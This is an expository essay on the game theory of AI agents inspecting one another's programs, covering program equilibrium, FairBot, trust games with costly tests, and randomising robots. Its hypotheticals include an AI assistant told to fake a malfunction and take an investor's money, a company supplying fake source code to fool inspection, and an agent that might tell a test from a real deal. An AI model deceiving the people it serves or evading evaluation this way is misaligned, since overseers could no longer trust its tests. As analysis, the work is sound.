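# Whether inspection costs matter when advanced AI agents face high stakes

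## The dispute over inspection costs

An AI agent is a software system that acts for a person or a firm. It can search, negotiate, pay, and pass work to other agents. Because it is a program, another agent may be able to inspect it before dealing with it. Inspection means reading the program, running it in a test environment or analysing it in some other way to predict what it will do. People have no way of judging one another that is as direct. Inspection could let an agent cooperate with trustworthy strangers and refuse the rest.

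Inspection also has a cost in money, computing or delay, and writers on AI disagree about how much this matters, mostly without addressing each other. Some consider the cost negligible for capable agents with a lot at stake. Others argue that it decides the outcome wherever agents make huge numbers of tiny deals, because programs that skip inspection earn more and spread. Both views rely on a small body of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

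### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space and withholding their own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the following traditional payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

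| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

In a trust game only one side takes a risk. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe one in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and she could let a company's AI assistant invest it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and the company split. But the company may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

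| | Company cooperates | Company defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If Alice cannot check the assistant, then in every Nash equilibrium the company would defect with high probability. Alice expects this and walks away, so each side forgoes $25,000.

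The stakes of a deal are what an agent gains if the other side cooperates (G) and what it loses if it trusts a defector (L). For Alice, G is $25,000 and L is $100,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, G is 2 and L is 1, measured relative to the payoff from mutual defection.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that acts for it and can read the other player's program. Tennenholtz showed that a very short program can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even when the players meet only once. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome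 that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The idea is older than his paper. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues trace it to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, and to Douglas Hofstadter, who called such reasoning "superrationality". In the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined machines that exchange their code before play, though he still thought cooperation irrational. In the same decade, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each wrote down the exact-copy program that Tennenholtz later rediscovered.

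Requiring exact copies is brittle because two programs with the same behaviour but different wording will defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged the arrangement unlikely to arise in practice. To avoid this problem, Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), who prove a version for programs with limited search time in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, and some 95% guessed defection. Oesterheld's own alternative is a program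 that can simulate the other program, which means running it to see what it does. His program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other without end. At 5%, the chain stops after twenty runs on average.

The original models assign no inspection cost to any of these programs, but the methods require vastly different amounts of computation. Comparing two files takes almost none. Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Barasz and colleagues conceded that their agents might need "intractably long computations". Critch and colleagues answer that the search can follow any order, and that both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second if the right proof comes first.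 But somebody must know roughly how the other agent works before preparing that proof, which makes the faster method less flexible.

Language models offer another way to inspect code, by reading it roughly as a programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are a lower bound on what current models can do. Still, an inspection that takes little effort may be wrong, and an answer that is wrong one time in eight is less useful than a certain one.

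### What a check costs, and when it stops paying

The inspection cost, written c, is what one inspection costs the agent that makes it. It can take three forms, which scale differently as deals get bigger. The first is a fixed sum, which becomes a smaller share of a bigger deal. Kovařík and colleagues suppose that Alice can hire a programmer to test the assistant for $7,000, and on a $10 million investment the same fee would be 0.07% of the money. The second is a share of the payoff, like an estate agent's percentage, which stays the same fraction however big the deal is. The third is delay, which costs whatever the agent loses by waiting. That may be nothing for a house purchase, but it is the whole deal if an offer lapses within a second. On delay, Barasz and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Lance Fortnow about program games in which longer computation lowers the payoff.

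Each kind of inspection cost has a break-even level, above which inspecting others and cooperating with the trustworthy ones is no longer worthwhile. That level depends on how honest everyone else is. If one company in a thousand would cheat Alice out of $100,000, a check saves her $100 on average, so a check that costs more than that is a bad buy. The same problem arises among programs. A reader is a program that pays to inspect others and cooperates only with those that pass. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates and never inspects, and a defector always takes advantage. If readers keep defectors out, nearly everyone cooperates, and a reader then pays for information it does not need. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earns 3 − c, where c is the cost of inspection, while an unconditional cooperator earns 3. Unconditional cooperators therefore replace readers, and a defector can then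 earn 5 by exploiting them.

How far this argument applies depends on what the readers test for. It fails if they test for exact copies of themselves. An unconditional cooperator is a different text, so the others defect against it and it gets 0. Skipping the check is therefore punished, and the equilibrium survives any c below 2, the point at which a player would do as well by defecting without looking. FairBot lacks this protection because it cooperates with anything that provably cooperates, including unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues disliked this feature for a different reason, that FairBot passes up an easy gain, and designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against defectors. Critch and colleagues remark that such programs could eliminate unconditional cooperators and so make life harder for defectors, but they leave open what happens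 when PrudentBot's extra search also has a cost. This remedy is not available to Alice, because the company she inspects is trusting nobody, so she has no carelessness to punish.

### The case that the cost hardly matters

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an early version of the low-cost view in *trade or merge?* (2008), a mailing-list message that compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two corporations. Corporations that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Corporations that merge avoid some of these problems but take on the cost of managers and staff whose interests differ from the owners'. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits firms. A 2019 post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, went further and called it likely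 that AIs will coordinate at lower cost and on a greater scale than humans can, for example by combining their goals into one agent. The post does not discuss inspection costs, but two agents could hardly combine their goals safely without learning each other's goals, so merging at low cost seems to require that inspection costs be low too.

Replies to the post disputed its premise. One reader objected that dividing the gains is a large part of what makes cooperation hard, and that AIs will have to bargain too. Another pointed out that software which can copy itself anywhere is harder to punish than a person with a body, and that AIs may differ so much that they find each other less predictable. Dai answered that designers or evolution will search a far wider range of possible minds than biology did, that some of these minds will be much better at coordinating, and that this ability is a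 competitive advantage. A further reply argued that selection also favours whoever enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai responded that he meant cooperation backed by some mechanism that makes it mutual. Inspection is one such mechanism, but the exchange does not discuss what it costs to run.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, builds on Ronald Coase's argument that the costs of using markets, such as finding prices, negotiating and monitoring, explain much of how firms and markets are organized. AI agents may perform these tasks at very low marginal cost. For high-stakes deals such as house purchases and investments, the paper expects thorough due diligence "at near-zero marginal cost". Delay also matters less, because an agent can pursue many negotiations at once and start them long in advance. The paper adds that verified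 identities, credentials and reputations could make it worth negotiating even over purchases too small to bother with today.

Proponents of the low-cost view argue that inspection is mostly computation, that computation gets cheaper, and that a fixed cost matters less as the stakes grow, so an agent with millions to lose would be foolish not to inspect. The weak step is the assumption that the cost is fixed. Shahidi and colleagues themselves note that if an agent's performance depends on how much computing it gets, prices could rise in proportion to the stakes, though they expect diminishing returns to limit the increase.

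### The case that the cost binds

No single author states the opposing view in full. Its claims about the size of deals and the difficulty of checking come from writers on agent markets and delegation, and its claim about the spread of careless programs comes from game theory.

The argument that inspection costs matter is strongest for small deals. *The Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on blockchain payments between machines, describes a hypothetical agent that pays a tenth of a cent for one query to a model and far less for a database record. Human review would cost far more than such a payment, and even an automated inspection would have to be extremely cheap to be worthwhile. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect a minimum task size below which negotiating, contracting and verifying cost more than the task is worth.

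The view that inspection costs will be low may also fail for large deals. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that routine tasks will be easier to monitor when AIs do them, but that rigorous monitoring of high-consequence tasks may make delegating to an AI more expensive than using a human. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), agents make it cheap to call on outside services and combine them, but not equally cheap to confirm that the result is sound. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation gets cheaper while expert verification gets more expensive, and that the pressure to automate leads people to deploy systems unverified. Some checks are then still technically possible but no longer worth their cost.

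Much of this evidence concerns human experts judging finished work, not one program reading another. It carries over only where machines cannot do the judging, and *Redrawing the AI Map* allows that the problem should ease if it persists only because nobody has built the tools. A more direct worry is that inspections become outdated. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that an agent's instructions, credentials and tools can all change after someone has checked it. Repeating the check for every deal would keep the cost recurring. One check could instead cover many deals, but *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which proposes a test for telling AI agents from simple scripts on the web, finds that this lowers the average cost while giving a client more freedom to act as it likes after passing once.

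### Three things to ask of any case

Whether inspection costs matter depends on how large c is relative to G and L. A cost of $7,000 is modest for Alice but absurdly high for a database query, so a result about "costly inspection" means little without estimates of all three quantities.

The inspection cost c may grow with the stakes. A bigger deal may call for a deeper check, because the other side has more reason to hide something or because mistakes do more harm. If so, high stakes do not make the cost negligible.

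A selection result describes which programs become common when those that earn more are copied more. It applies if developers or users actually copy whatever earns most. It need not apply to a firm that chooses its agent for safety or requires it to inspect. A single program that handles millions of tiny deals and a few enormous ones is a harder case, because its owner may select it for its earnings on the tiny deals and then rely on it for the enormous ones.

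## An investor who can pay $7,000 to test a partner's program

Alice's trust game is the simplest setting for pricing an inspection. If she can't check the AI assistant, she doesn't invest, and she and the company (which Kovařík and colleagues call Bobble) each miss out on $25,000.

Now suppose Bobble shares part of the assistant's code, so that the $7,000 programmer can run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and tell Alice for certain what it will do. After a test, her only sensible policy is to invest if the assistant will cooperate and walk away if it won't, so the option to test adds one row to the payoff table. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

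| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without testing | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice tests first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice would end up with $18,000 if she always tested and Bobble always cooperated, but this is not a Nash equilibrium. If Bobble is certain to cooperate, Alice can skip the test and save $7,000, but then Bobble does better by taking the $150,000. If Bobble is certain to defect, Alice also has no reason to test, and she won't invest. Therefore, in any equilibrium where Alice sometimes tests, both sides have to be unpredictable.

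### How often Bobble cheats and how often Alice tests

Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. Blind trust earns Alice 25(1 − q) − 100q on average, and testing earns her 25(1 − q) − 7. Testing therefore replaces a chance q of losing 100 with a certain loss of 7. The two options are equally good when 100q = 7, so q is 7%. In general, q = c/L, where c is the inspection cost and L is what Alice loses if she trusts a defector. If Bobble defected more often than this, Alice would test every time and defecting would no longer be profitable. If it defected less often, she would never test and it would defect every time.

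The same reasoning applies to Bobble. It earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice tests. By defecting, it earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she tests. Defecting and cooperating earn the same on average when Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she tests with probability 5/6.

Alice's expected gain is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. Without the test, both would have got nothing. Bobble earns as much as it would if Alice trusted it completely and it never cheated, so Alice bears the whole burden of the inspection cost.

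The same calculation gives the break-even cost. Alice's expected gain is G(1 − c/L) − c, where G is what she gains from cooperation, and this is positive when c is below GL/(G + L). With her numbers, that limit is $25,000 × $100,000 / $125,000, or $20,000. At that price Bobble would defect 20% of the time, so an investment would have a 20% chance of losing $100,000 and an 80% chance of gaining $25,000, for an expected value of zero. The break-even cost is lower than the $25,000 she hopes to gain because Bobble defects more often when the test costs more.

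Bobble earns $25,000 whenever the test costs less than $20,000. It has good reason to get the price under the break-even level, for instance by writing clearer code, but in this model it has no reason to reduce the price further.

### Cheaper tests do not mean more testing

Alice's probability of testing, 5/6, does not depend on the inspection cost. If the programmer charged $700 instead of $7,000, Alice would still test in five deals out of six, and Bobble would defect 0.7% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove a version of this for every two-player game with finitely many actions. Except at a finite number of breakpoints, changing the cost does not affect the tester's strategy, while the other player's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

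They also prove that whenever a player tests sometimes but not always, the information is worth exactly what it costs. Alice pays $7,000 for a test that prevents a $100,000 loss 7% of the time, so it saves her $7,000 on average. No single test therefore leaves her better off, on average, than blind trust would. She still benefits from being able to test, because the risk of a test keeps Bobble mostly honest.

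Economists know this pattern from the inspection game, a standard model of police and offenders. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the equilibrium crime rate as the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching someone, and the inspection rate as the gain from crime divided by the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections but leaves crime unchanged. The paper also shows that if people copy whoever earns more, the two rates circle around these values and never settle. In a finite population, however, chance eventually makes one behaviour universal, and high penalties do suppress crime.

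Real players behave only partly as the theory predicts. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), 200 people played a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but inspectors also inspected more, contrary to the theory.

Language models are also swayed by their own payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which the equilibrium is to choose each of two options half the time, even if one carries a much bigger prize. When that prize was largest, every model that reasoned before answering chose that option at least 95% of the time. Several worked out the equilibrium in their reasoning and then justified picking one option anyway. A random-number tool brought two of the six close to equilibrium play, but an opponent who had studied the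 other four could still earn roughly 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium. The commercial models tested were not their makers' strongest, so stronger ones may do better.

I would therefore treat the 7% and the 5/6 as benchmarks, not forecasts.

 

An agent acting for Alice might well make the mistake of testing more often when she has more to lose. Testing every time instead of five times in six costs her only $1,167 more per deal, and it can even increase her earnings. If Bobble knows that Alice tests slightly more than five times in six, its best choice is always to cooperate, and she earns about $19,170. If it knows that she always tests, she earns $18,000. Both are more than $16,250. But once Bobble cooperates, Alice will want to skip the test, so she gains only if she can bind her agent to a testing rule and convince Bobble that she has done so.

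### The equilibrium without trust survives

A cheap test makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If Alice is certain that Bobble will defect, a test would tell her nothing new, so she walks away without testing. Bobble then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Kovařík and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the test is added, whenever the information is worth no more in that equilibrium than the test costs. Here the information is worth nothing, so the equilibrium remains at any positive price.

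Paying Alice to test would remove it, because she would then test regardless of what she expected. But in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that Bobble could arrange this in practice, because Alice would be tempted to put in less than full effort and keep part of the subsidy.

An earlier paper on commitment, by Felix Vardy (2004), reached a starker conclusion about games in which one player moves first and the other can pay to see the move. Any price, however small, destroys the first player's advantage in every equilibrium where neither side randomizes. The second player already expects a particular move and won't pay to confirm it, so the first player gains nothing by committing to a different one. Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended the finding to many standard models of competition between firms, where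 a small observation cost leaves payoffs the same as if nobody could observe anything. These results challenge the idea that a tiny cost must have a tiny effect. Alice avoids this outcome only because Bobble sometimes cheats, which gives her something to find out.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, reply that such results hold only if the second player is certain what the first will do. Any doubt about the first player's preferences or rationality gives observation some value. Morgan and Vardy likewise find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

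The higher the stakes, the less doubt Alice needs to justify a test. If she is about to walk away, a test is worth buying when the chance of finding a cooperative assistant, multiplied by $25,000, exceeds $7,000, so the chance must be above 28%. If the deal were a hundred times bigger and the test cost the same, any chance above 0.28% would be enough. High stakes therefore make mutual distrust much easier to escape.

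### A hundred times the money

The next case multiplies every payoff by 100, so that Alice invests $10 million, but keeps the price of the test at $7,000. The last column of the table shows what happens if the price also rises a hundredfold.

| | $100,000 deal, $7,000 test | $10 million deal, $7,000 test | $10 million deal, $700,000 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobble defects | 7% | 0.07% | 7% |
| Alice tests | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
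| Alice's gain under full trust | $25,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Alice's expected gain | $16,250 | $2,491,250 | $1,625,000 |
| Shortfall | $8,750 (35%) | $8,750 (0.35%) | $875,000 (35%) |

With a fixed price, Alice's shortfall is $8,750 in both deals. In the smaller deal, $5,833 of this goes on tests, since she pays $7,000 five times in six. Another $1,167 comes from betrayals, because about 1.2% of the time she skips the test and Bobble cheats, which loses her $100,000. The remaining $1,750 is profit she misses in the 7% of cases where Bobble would not have cooperated. These amounts are the same in the $10 million deal, because defection is a hundred times rarer but costs a hundred times as much. In general the shortfall is c(1 + G/L), which is 1.25c here.

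This is the best formal case for calling inspection costs negligible. Alice loses a fixed sum whatever the size of the deal, and that sum already includes the damage from cheating she fails to catch. But if the price of inspection grows in proportion to the deal, she loses 35% of her possible gain, just as before.

With these proportions, the break-even cost of a test is 20% of the sum invested, so a $7,000 test is not worth buying for any investment below $35,000. For a one-dollar deal, a test would have to cost less than 20 cents to be worthwhile.

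### What the model assumes about the test

The programmer in this story never makes a mistake. If the test missed some defectors, Bobble would earn 150 multiplied by the miss rate when it defects and 25 when it cooperates, even if Alice tested every time. Once the test misses more than one defector in six, Bobble always earns more by defecting, and trust collapses. This threshold doesn't depend on the price of the test or the size of the deal. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, since surpassed, had an error rate of 12 to 16% on a different task, which would be close to the threshold.

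False alarms add a cost that grows with the deal, so it never becomes negligible relative to the deal. Suppose the test wrongly fails one honest assistant in a hundred. In the $10 million deal, each false alarm costs Alice $2.5 million in lost profit. That averages $25,000 per test of an honest assistant, over three times the programmer's fee. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects about 0.32% of the time instead of 0.07%, and Alice's shortfall rises from $8,750 to about $39,900, which is still only 1.6% of her possible gain.

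High stakes let Alice pay for more tests. Two independent tests that each miss 20% of defectors would together miss 4%. But more tests do not help if Bobble has hidden its instructions from every test she can buy.

The assistant that Alice tests must be the one that handles her money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it, and that a company may refuse to share it because of privacy or trade secrets. The fixed-cost argument can work against Alice here. If a convincing fake costs Bobble $200,000, Bobble would lose money by making one to steal $150,000 but would profit by making one to steal $15 million.

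The model also assumes that the test predicts the result of any random choice the assistant makes, and that the assistant cannot tell a test from a real deal. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses the second assumption in a simple model of AI evaluation. Under that assumption, repeated tests can discipline even an agent whose goals conflict with the tester's, according to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026).

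Finally, only Alice can test, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players might want to. Even in the trust game, the outcome depends on whether Bobble can predict when Alice will skip the test. If it could, it would cheat her whenever she skipped it, so she would have to test every time. That would earn her $18,000, more than she gets by testing unpredictably.

### Where a cheap test does harm

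As in Alice's case, testing can help in what Kovařík and colleagues call generalized trust games, where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the one open to testing could visibly commit to a single action. They prove that a cheap enough test creates an equilibrium in these games that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, provided the tester never has to choose between replies that are equally good for the tester but affect the other player differently. For games in general, they prove that determining whether testing helps is computationally intractable in the worst case, and they give several examples in which testing does not help.

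In any game where one side's gain is the other's loss, testing can never help the player who can be tested. Suppose two players each pick a number, and the tester wins a dollar from the other if the numbers match and loses a dollar if they don't. A tester who can read the other player's choice can match it and win every time.

Testing can also hurt the tester, even when it is free and voluntary. In the following game, the tester chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell.

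| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without testing, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the tester does. The tester therefore chooses Down and gets 2. If the tester can look first, the column player can choose Right, confident that the tester will see this and reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the tester gets only 1.

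A cheap test harms both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Alice proposes a startup to Bob that would earn each of them 100. Bob will protect his share with a four-letter password. If Alice guesses it, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10, but a wrong guess sends her to prison, with a payoff of −999. Without a way to test Bob, she doesn't risk a guess, and the startup goes ahead. But if she can cheaply simulate him, she can learn the password and rob him. Bob foresees this and turns her down.

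Kovařík and colleagues combine this startup with the guessing game to show that an intermediate inspection cost can be best. Bob chooses between the honest startup and a rigged guessing game that would almost certainly cost Alice 150. If Alice cannot test, she expects the rigged game and refuses to play. If testing is free, Bob refuses, because she would beat him at the rigged game and rob him in the startup. If testing costs 101, it is worthwhile for Alice as a defence against the rigged game, but slightly too expensive if she only wants to steal 100. She tests a quarter of the time, Bob nearly always picks the startup, and Alice earns about 100 and Bob about 75. If the payoffs grow 100-fold while the test still costs 101, stealing the password becomes worthwhile again, so Bob has good reason to stay away.

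## A partner whose program can randomise

The programmer in the last section could tell Alice exactly what the assistant would do. An inspection can't reveal this if the assistant decides with a random number generator that Alice can't predict. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when an inspection reveals only the odds. Alice might learn that a program cooperates 90% of the time, but not whether it will cooperate today.

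They illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob enters a robot that picks each move a third of the time. An opponent who can predict the robot's random draws by inspecting it wins every game, while one who learns only the odds gains no advantage. But if Bob picks at random among three robots, each of which always plays the same move, either kind of inspection reveals his move.

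A small inspection cost did only a little harm when Alice could predict the move itself, but any cost above zero can destroy cooperation completely when she can learn only the odds of each move.

### A $100,000 loan and a $2,000 inspection

Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which his robot will handle (the "robot" may be nothing more than software). If the robot cooperates, it makes a profit of $40,000, which they split. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

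| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lends | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice can inspect the robot for $2,000. If the inspection revealed the robot's actual move, the last section's formulas would apply, so Bob would defect 2% of the time and Alice would earn $17,600 on average. Suppose instead that she learns only p, the probability that the robot cooperates. If she then lends, she earns 120p − 100 on average and Bob earns 100 − 80p, both in thousands of dollars.

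Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, which earns him $20,000. If he lowers p to 99%, he expects to earn $20,800, and Alice will still lend after inspecting because she expects to make $18,800. He can lower p as far as 85%, where she expects $2,000 from the loan, just enough to cover the inspection, and he expects $32,000.

He can go further still, because Alice has already paid for the inspection by the time she decides. If she finds an 84% robot, lending earns her $800 and refusing earns her nothing, so she lends. The fee is a sunk cost and no longer affects her choice. Bob's best robot therefore cooperates 100/120 of the time, or 83.3%, where lending is worth exactly nothing to her and $33,333 to him. (The model assumes that she lends when she is indifferent. If she didn't, Bob could raise p by a hair.)

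Alice can foresee that even the best robot she could find would be worth nothing to her and that finding it would cost her $2,000, so she never inspects. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects. Alice therefore refuses the loan, and this is the only equilibrium.

In the last section, Bobble's occasional cheating kept inspection worthwhile because it gave Alice something to find out. That doesn't work here, because although Bob could mix 83.3% robots with outright defectors, and an inspection would tell them apart, Alice makes no money from either. She can avoid the defectors for free by refusing every loan.

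### Multiplying the stakes

If Alice lends $10 million instead, with every payoff 100 times larger and the inspection still costing $2,000, the robot that just covers her fee cooperates 83.35% of the time rather than 85%. Bob still does best with a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, so Alice still refuses. In both deals, Bob gains $1,333 by choosing that robot over the one that just covers her fee. His gain is two-thirds of the fee whatever the size of the loan, so even a one-cent fee would end cooperation.

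If inspection were free, Alice would inspect, Bob would submit the 83.3% robot, and he would earn $33,333 on the smaller loan while she earned nothing. Even the smallest fee would therefore end the deal, costing Bob $33,333 and Alice nothing. On the $10 million loan, it would cost him $3.3 million. He would give up a few thousand dollars to her to save the deal, but she would have to pay to check that he had done so, and if he expected her to pay, he would do better to submit the 83.3% robot.

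This is the best argument that even a very small cost can matter, but it is rather fragile because it depends on Alice accepting any robot that is better than nothing. Suppose her own agent refuses every robot it finds below 90%, and Bob knows this. The reasoning of the last section then applies again. Bob submits a 90% robot 98% of the time and a defector otherwise, and Alice inspects 72% of the time and otherwise lends blindly. Alice earns $5,840 and Bob earns $28,000. However, her agent has to turn down an 85% robot on which it expects to make $2,000. A developer can write such a rule into the agent's code, which may make it firmer than a person's resolve, but Bob has to be convinced that the rule is there.

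### Trusting Bob only partly

Kovařík and colleagues offer a different remedy, which doesn't require Alice to act against her interests. They give her a third option, under which she earns less if the robot cooperates but loses much less if it defects. For example, she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
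| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full trust earns Alice 120p − 100, as before, and partial trust earns her 35p − 25. The two are equal when p is 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob's robot cooperates less often than that and Alice has inspected it, she will switch to partial trust, and his earnings will drop from $29,400 to about $11,800. He therefore has the robot cooperate 88.2% of the time, which earns Alice $5,882 before she pays for the inspection. That gives her a reason to look for such a robot.

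In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot and sometimes a pure defector, while Alice either inspects or partially trusts him without inspecting. With a $2,000 fee, the payoffs imply that Bob submits a defector 8% of the time and Alice inspects 31% of the time. Alice earns about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both do better than with no deal, but Alice gets less than a fifth of the $17,600 she would have made in the original game if she could have predicted the robot's move.

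High stakes do help here. On a $10 million loan with the same fee, Alice earns about $586,000, within half a percent of what she would make from the 88.2% robot if there were no fee and no defectors. But full cooperation would have earned her $2 million. Most of her loss now comes from Bob's shading of the odds, which grows with the loan, and very little comes from the fee.

The cautious option works as partial trust only if it has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. Here its ratio is 10 to 25, against 20 to 100 for full trust. Simply lending half as much would not work, because Alice would stand to gain 10 or lose 50 and would again break even at 83.3%. The general theorem also requires that Bob earn enough from full trust to make it worth protecting.

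The robot must also be unable to see which option Alice has chosen. The paper proves that if the robot sees Alice's move before acting, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both, then learning the odds never creates an equilibrium better for both players. Such a robot can treat her harshly after every move but one, and after that one give her no more than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. She then gains nothing by paying for an inspection. The original loan is such a game, because the robot's choice only matters once Alice has lent the money.

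Learning the odds can also help when two players need to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob can do business only if they independently choose the same venture from several, and each prefers a different one. Inspection can tell Alice which venture Bob's robot will choose. The paper proves that this can make both better off than any equilibrium without inspection, if Bob does badly enough when Alice chooses the same venture but then declines to trust him.

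In some games, letting Alice learn only the odds of Bob's moves helps both players when exact prediction would not, because it leaves Bob some privacy. The startup in the last section fell through because Alice could simulate Bob and learn his password. If his program generates the password at random and she can learn only the odds, the password stays secret. As with exact prediction, working out whether this kind of inspection helps in an arbitrary game is computationally intractable.

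### An older puzzle about moving first

Economists found a similar problem in games where one player, the leader, moves first and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds. Moving first is often an advantage because the follower has to adapt to what the leader has committed to. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to odds does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players move at once. Bob's 83.3% robot is such a commitment, and it gives him a very high payoff as long as Alice can see the odds for free.

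Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) showed how easily the advantage can disappear. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) used a simple game of the same kind, modelled on two firms choosing how much to produce. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first, and the labels are simplified.

| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
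|---|---|---|
| Leader pushes | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, the leader pushes, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, holding back is better for the leader no matter what the follower does, so the follower competes and the leader gets only 3.20.

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. In a pure equilibrium, each player chooses one course of action with certainty and correctly expects the other's choice. A follower who is certain that the leader pushed will treat a report of holding back as a mistake and yield anyway. But then the leader can hold back and collect 6.40, so pushing can't be part of a pure equilibrium, and the leader loses the advantage of moving first.

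The same logic underlies the last section's result about accurate but costly reports, from Vardy (2004), *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*.

Mixed equilibria, in which at least one player randomises, can preserve more of the leader's advantage. If the leader is a little unpredictable, the follower has a reason to look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that Vardy's game has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the leader's advantage when the inspection cost is low enough. For noisy reports, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens found a mixed equilibrium in 1997 that approaches the leader's preferred outcome as the noise disappears. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader pushes 99% of the time in this equilibrium.

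Morgan and Vardy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found games where randomizing does not solve the problem of costly observation. In a contest such as lobbying, each side chooses how much to spend from a continuous range. Whatever the follower does, the leader has a single best amount to spend, so it has no reason to randomize. The follower can predict that amount and won't pay even a tiny sum to see it.

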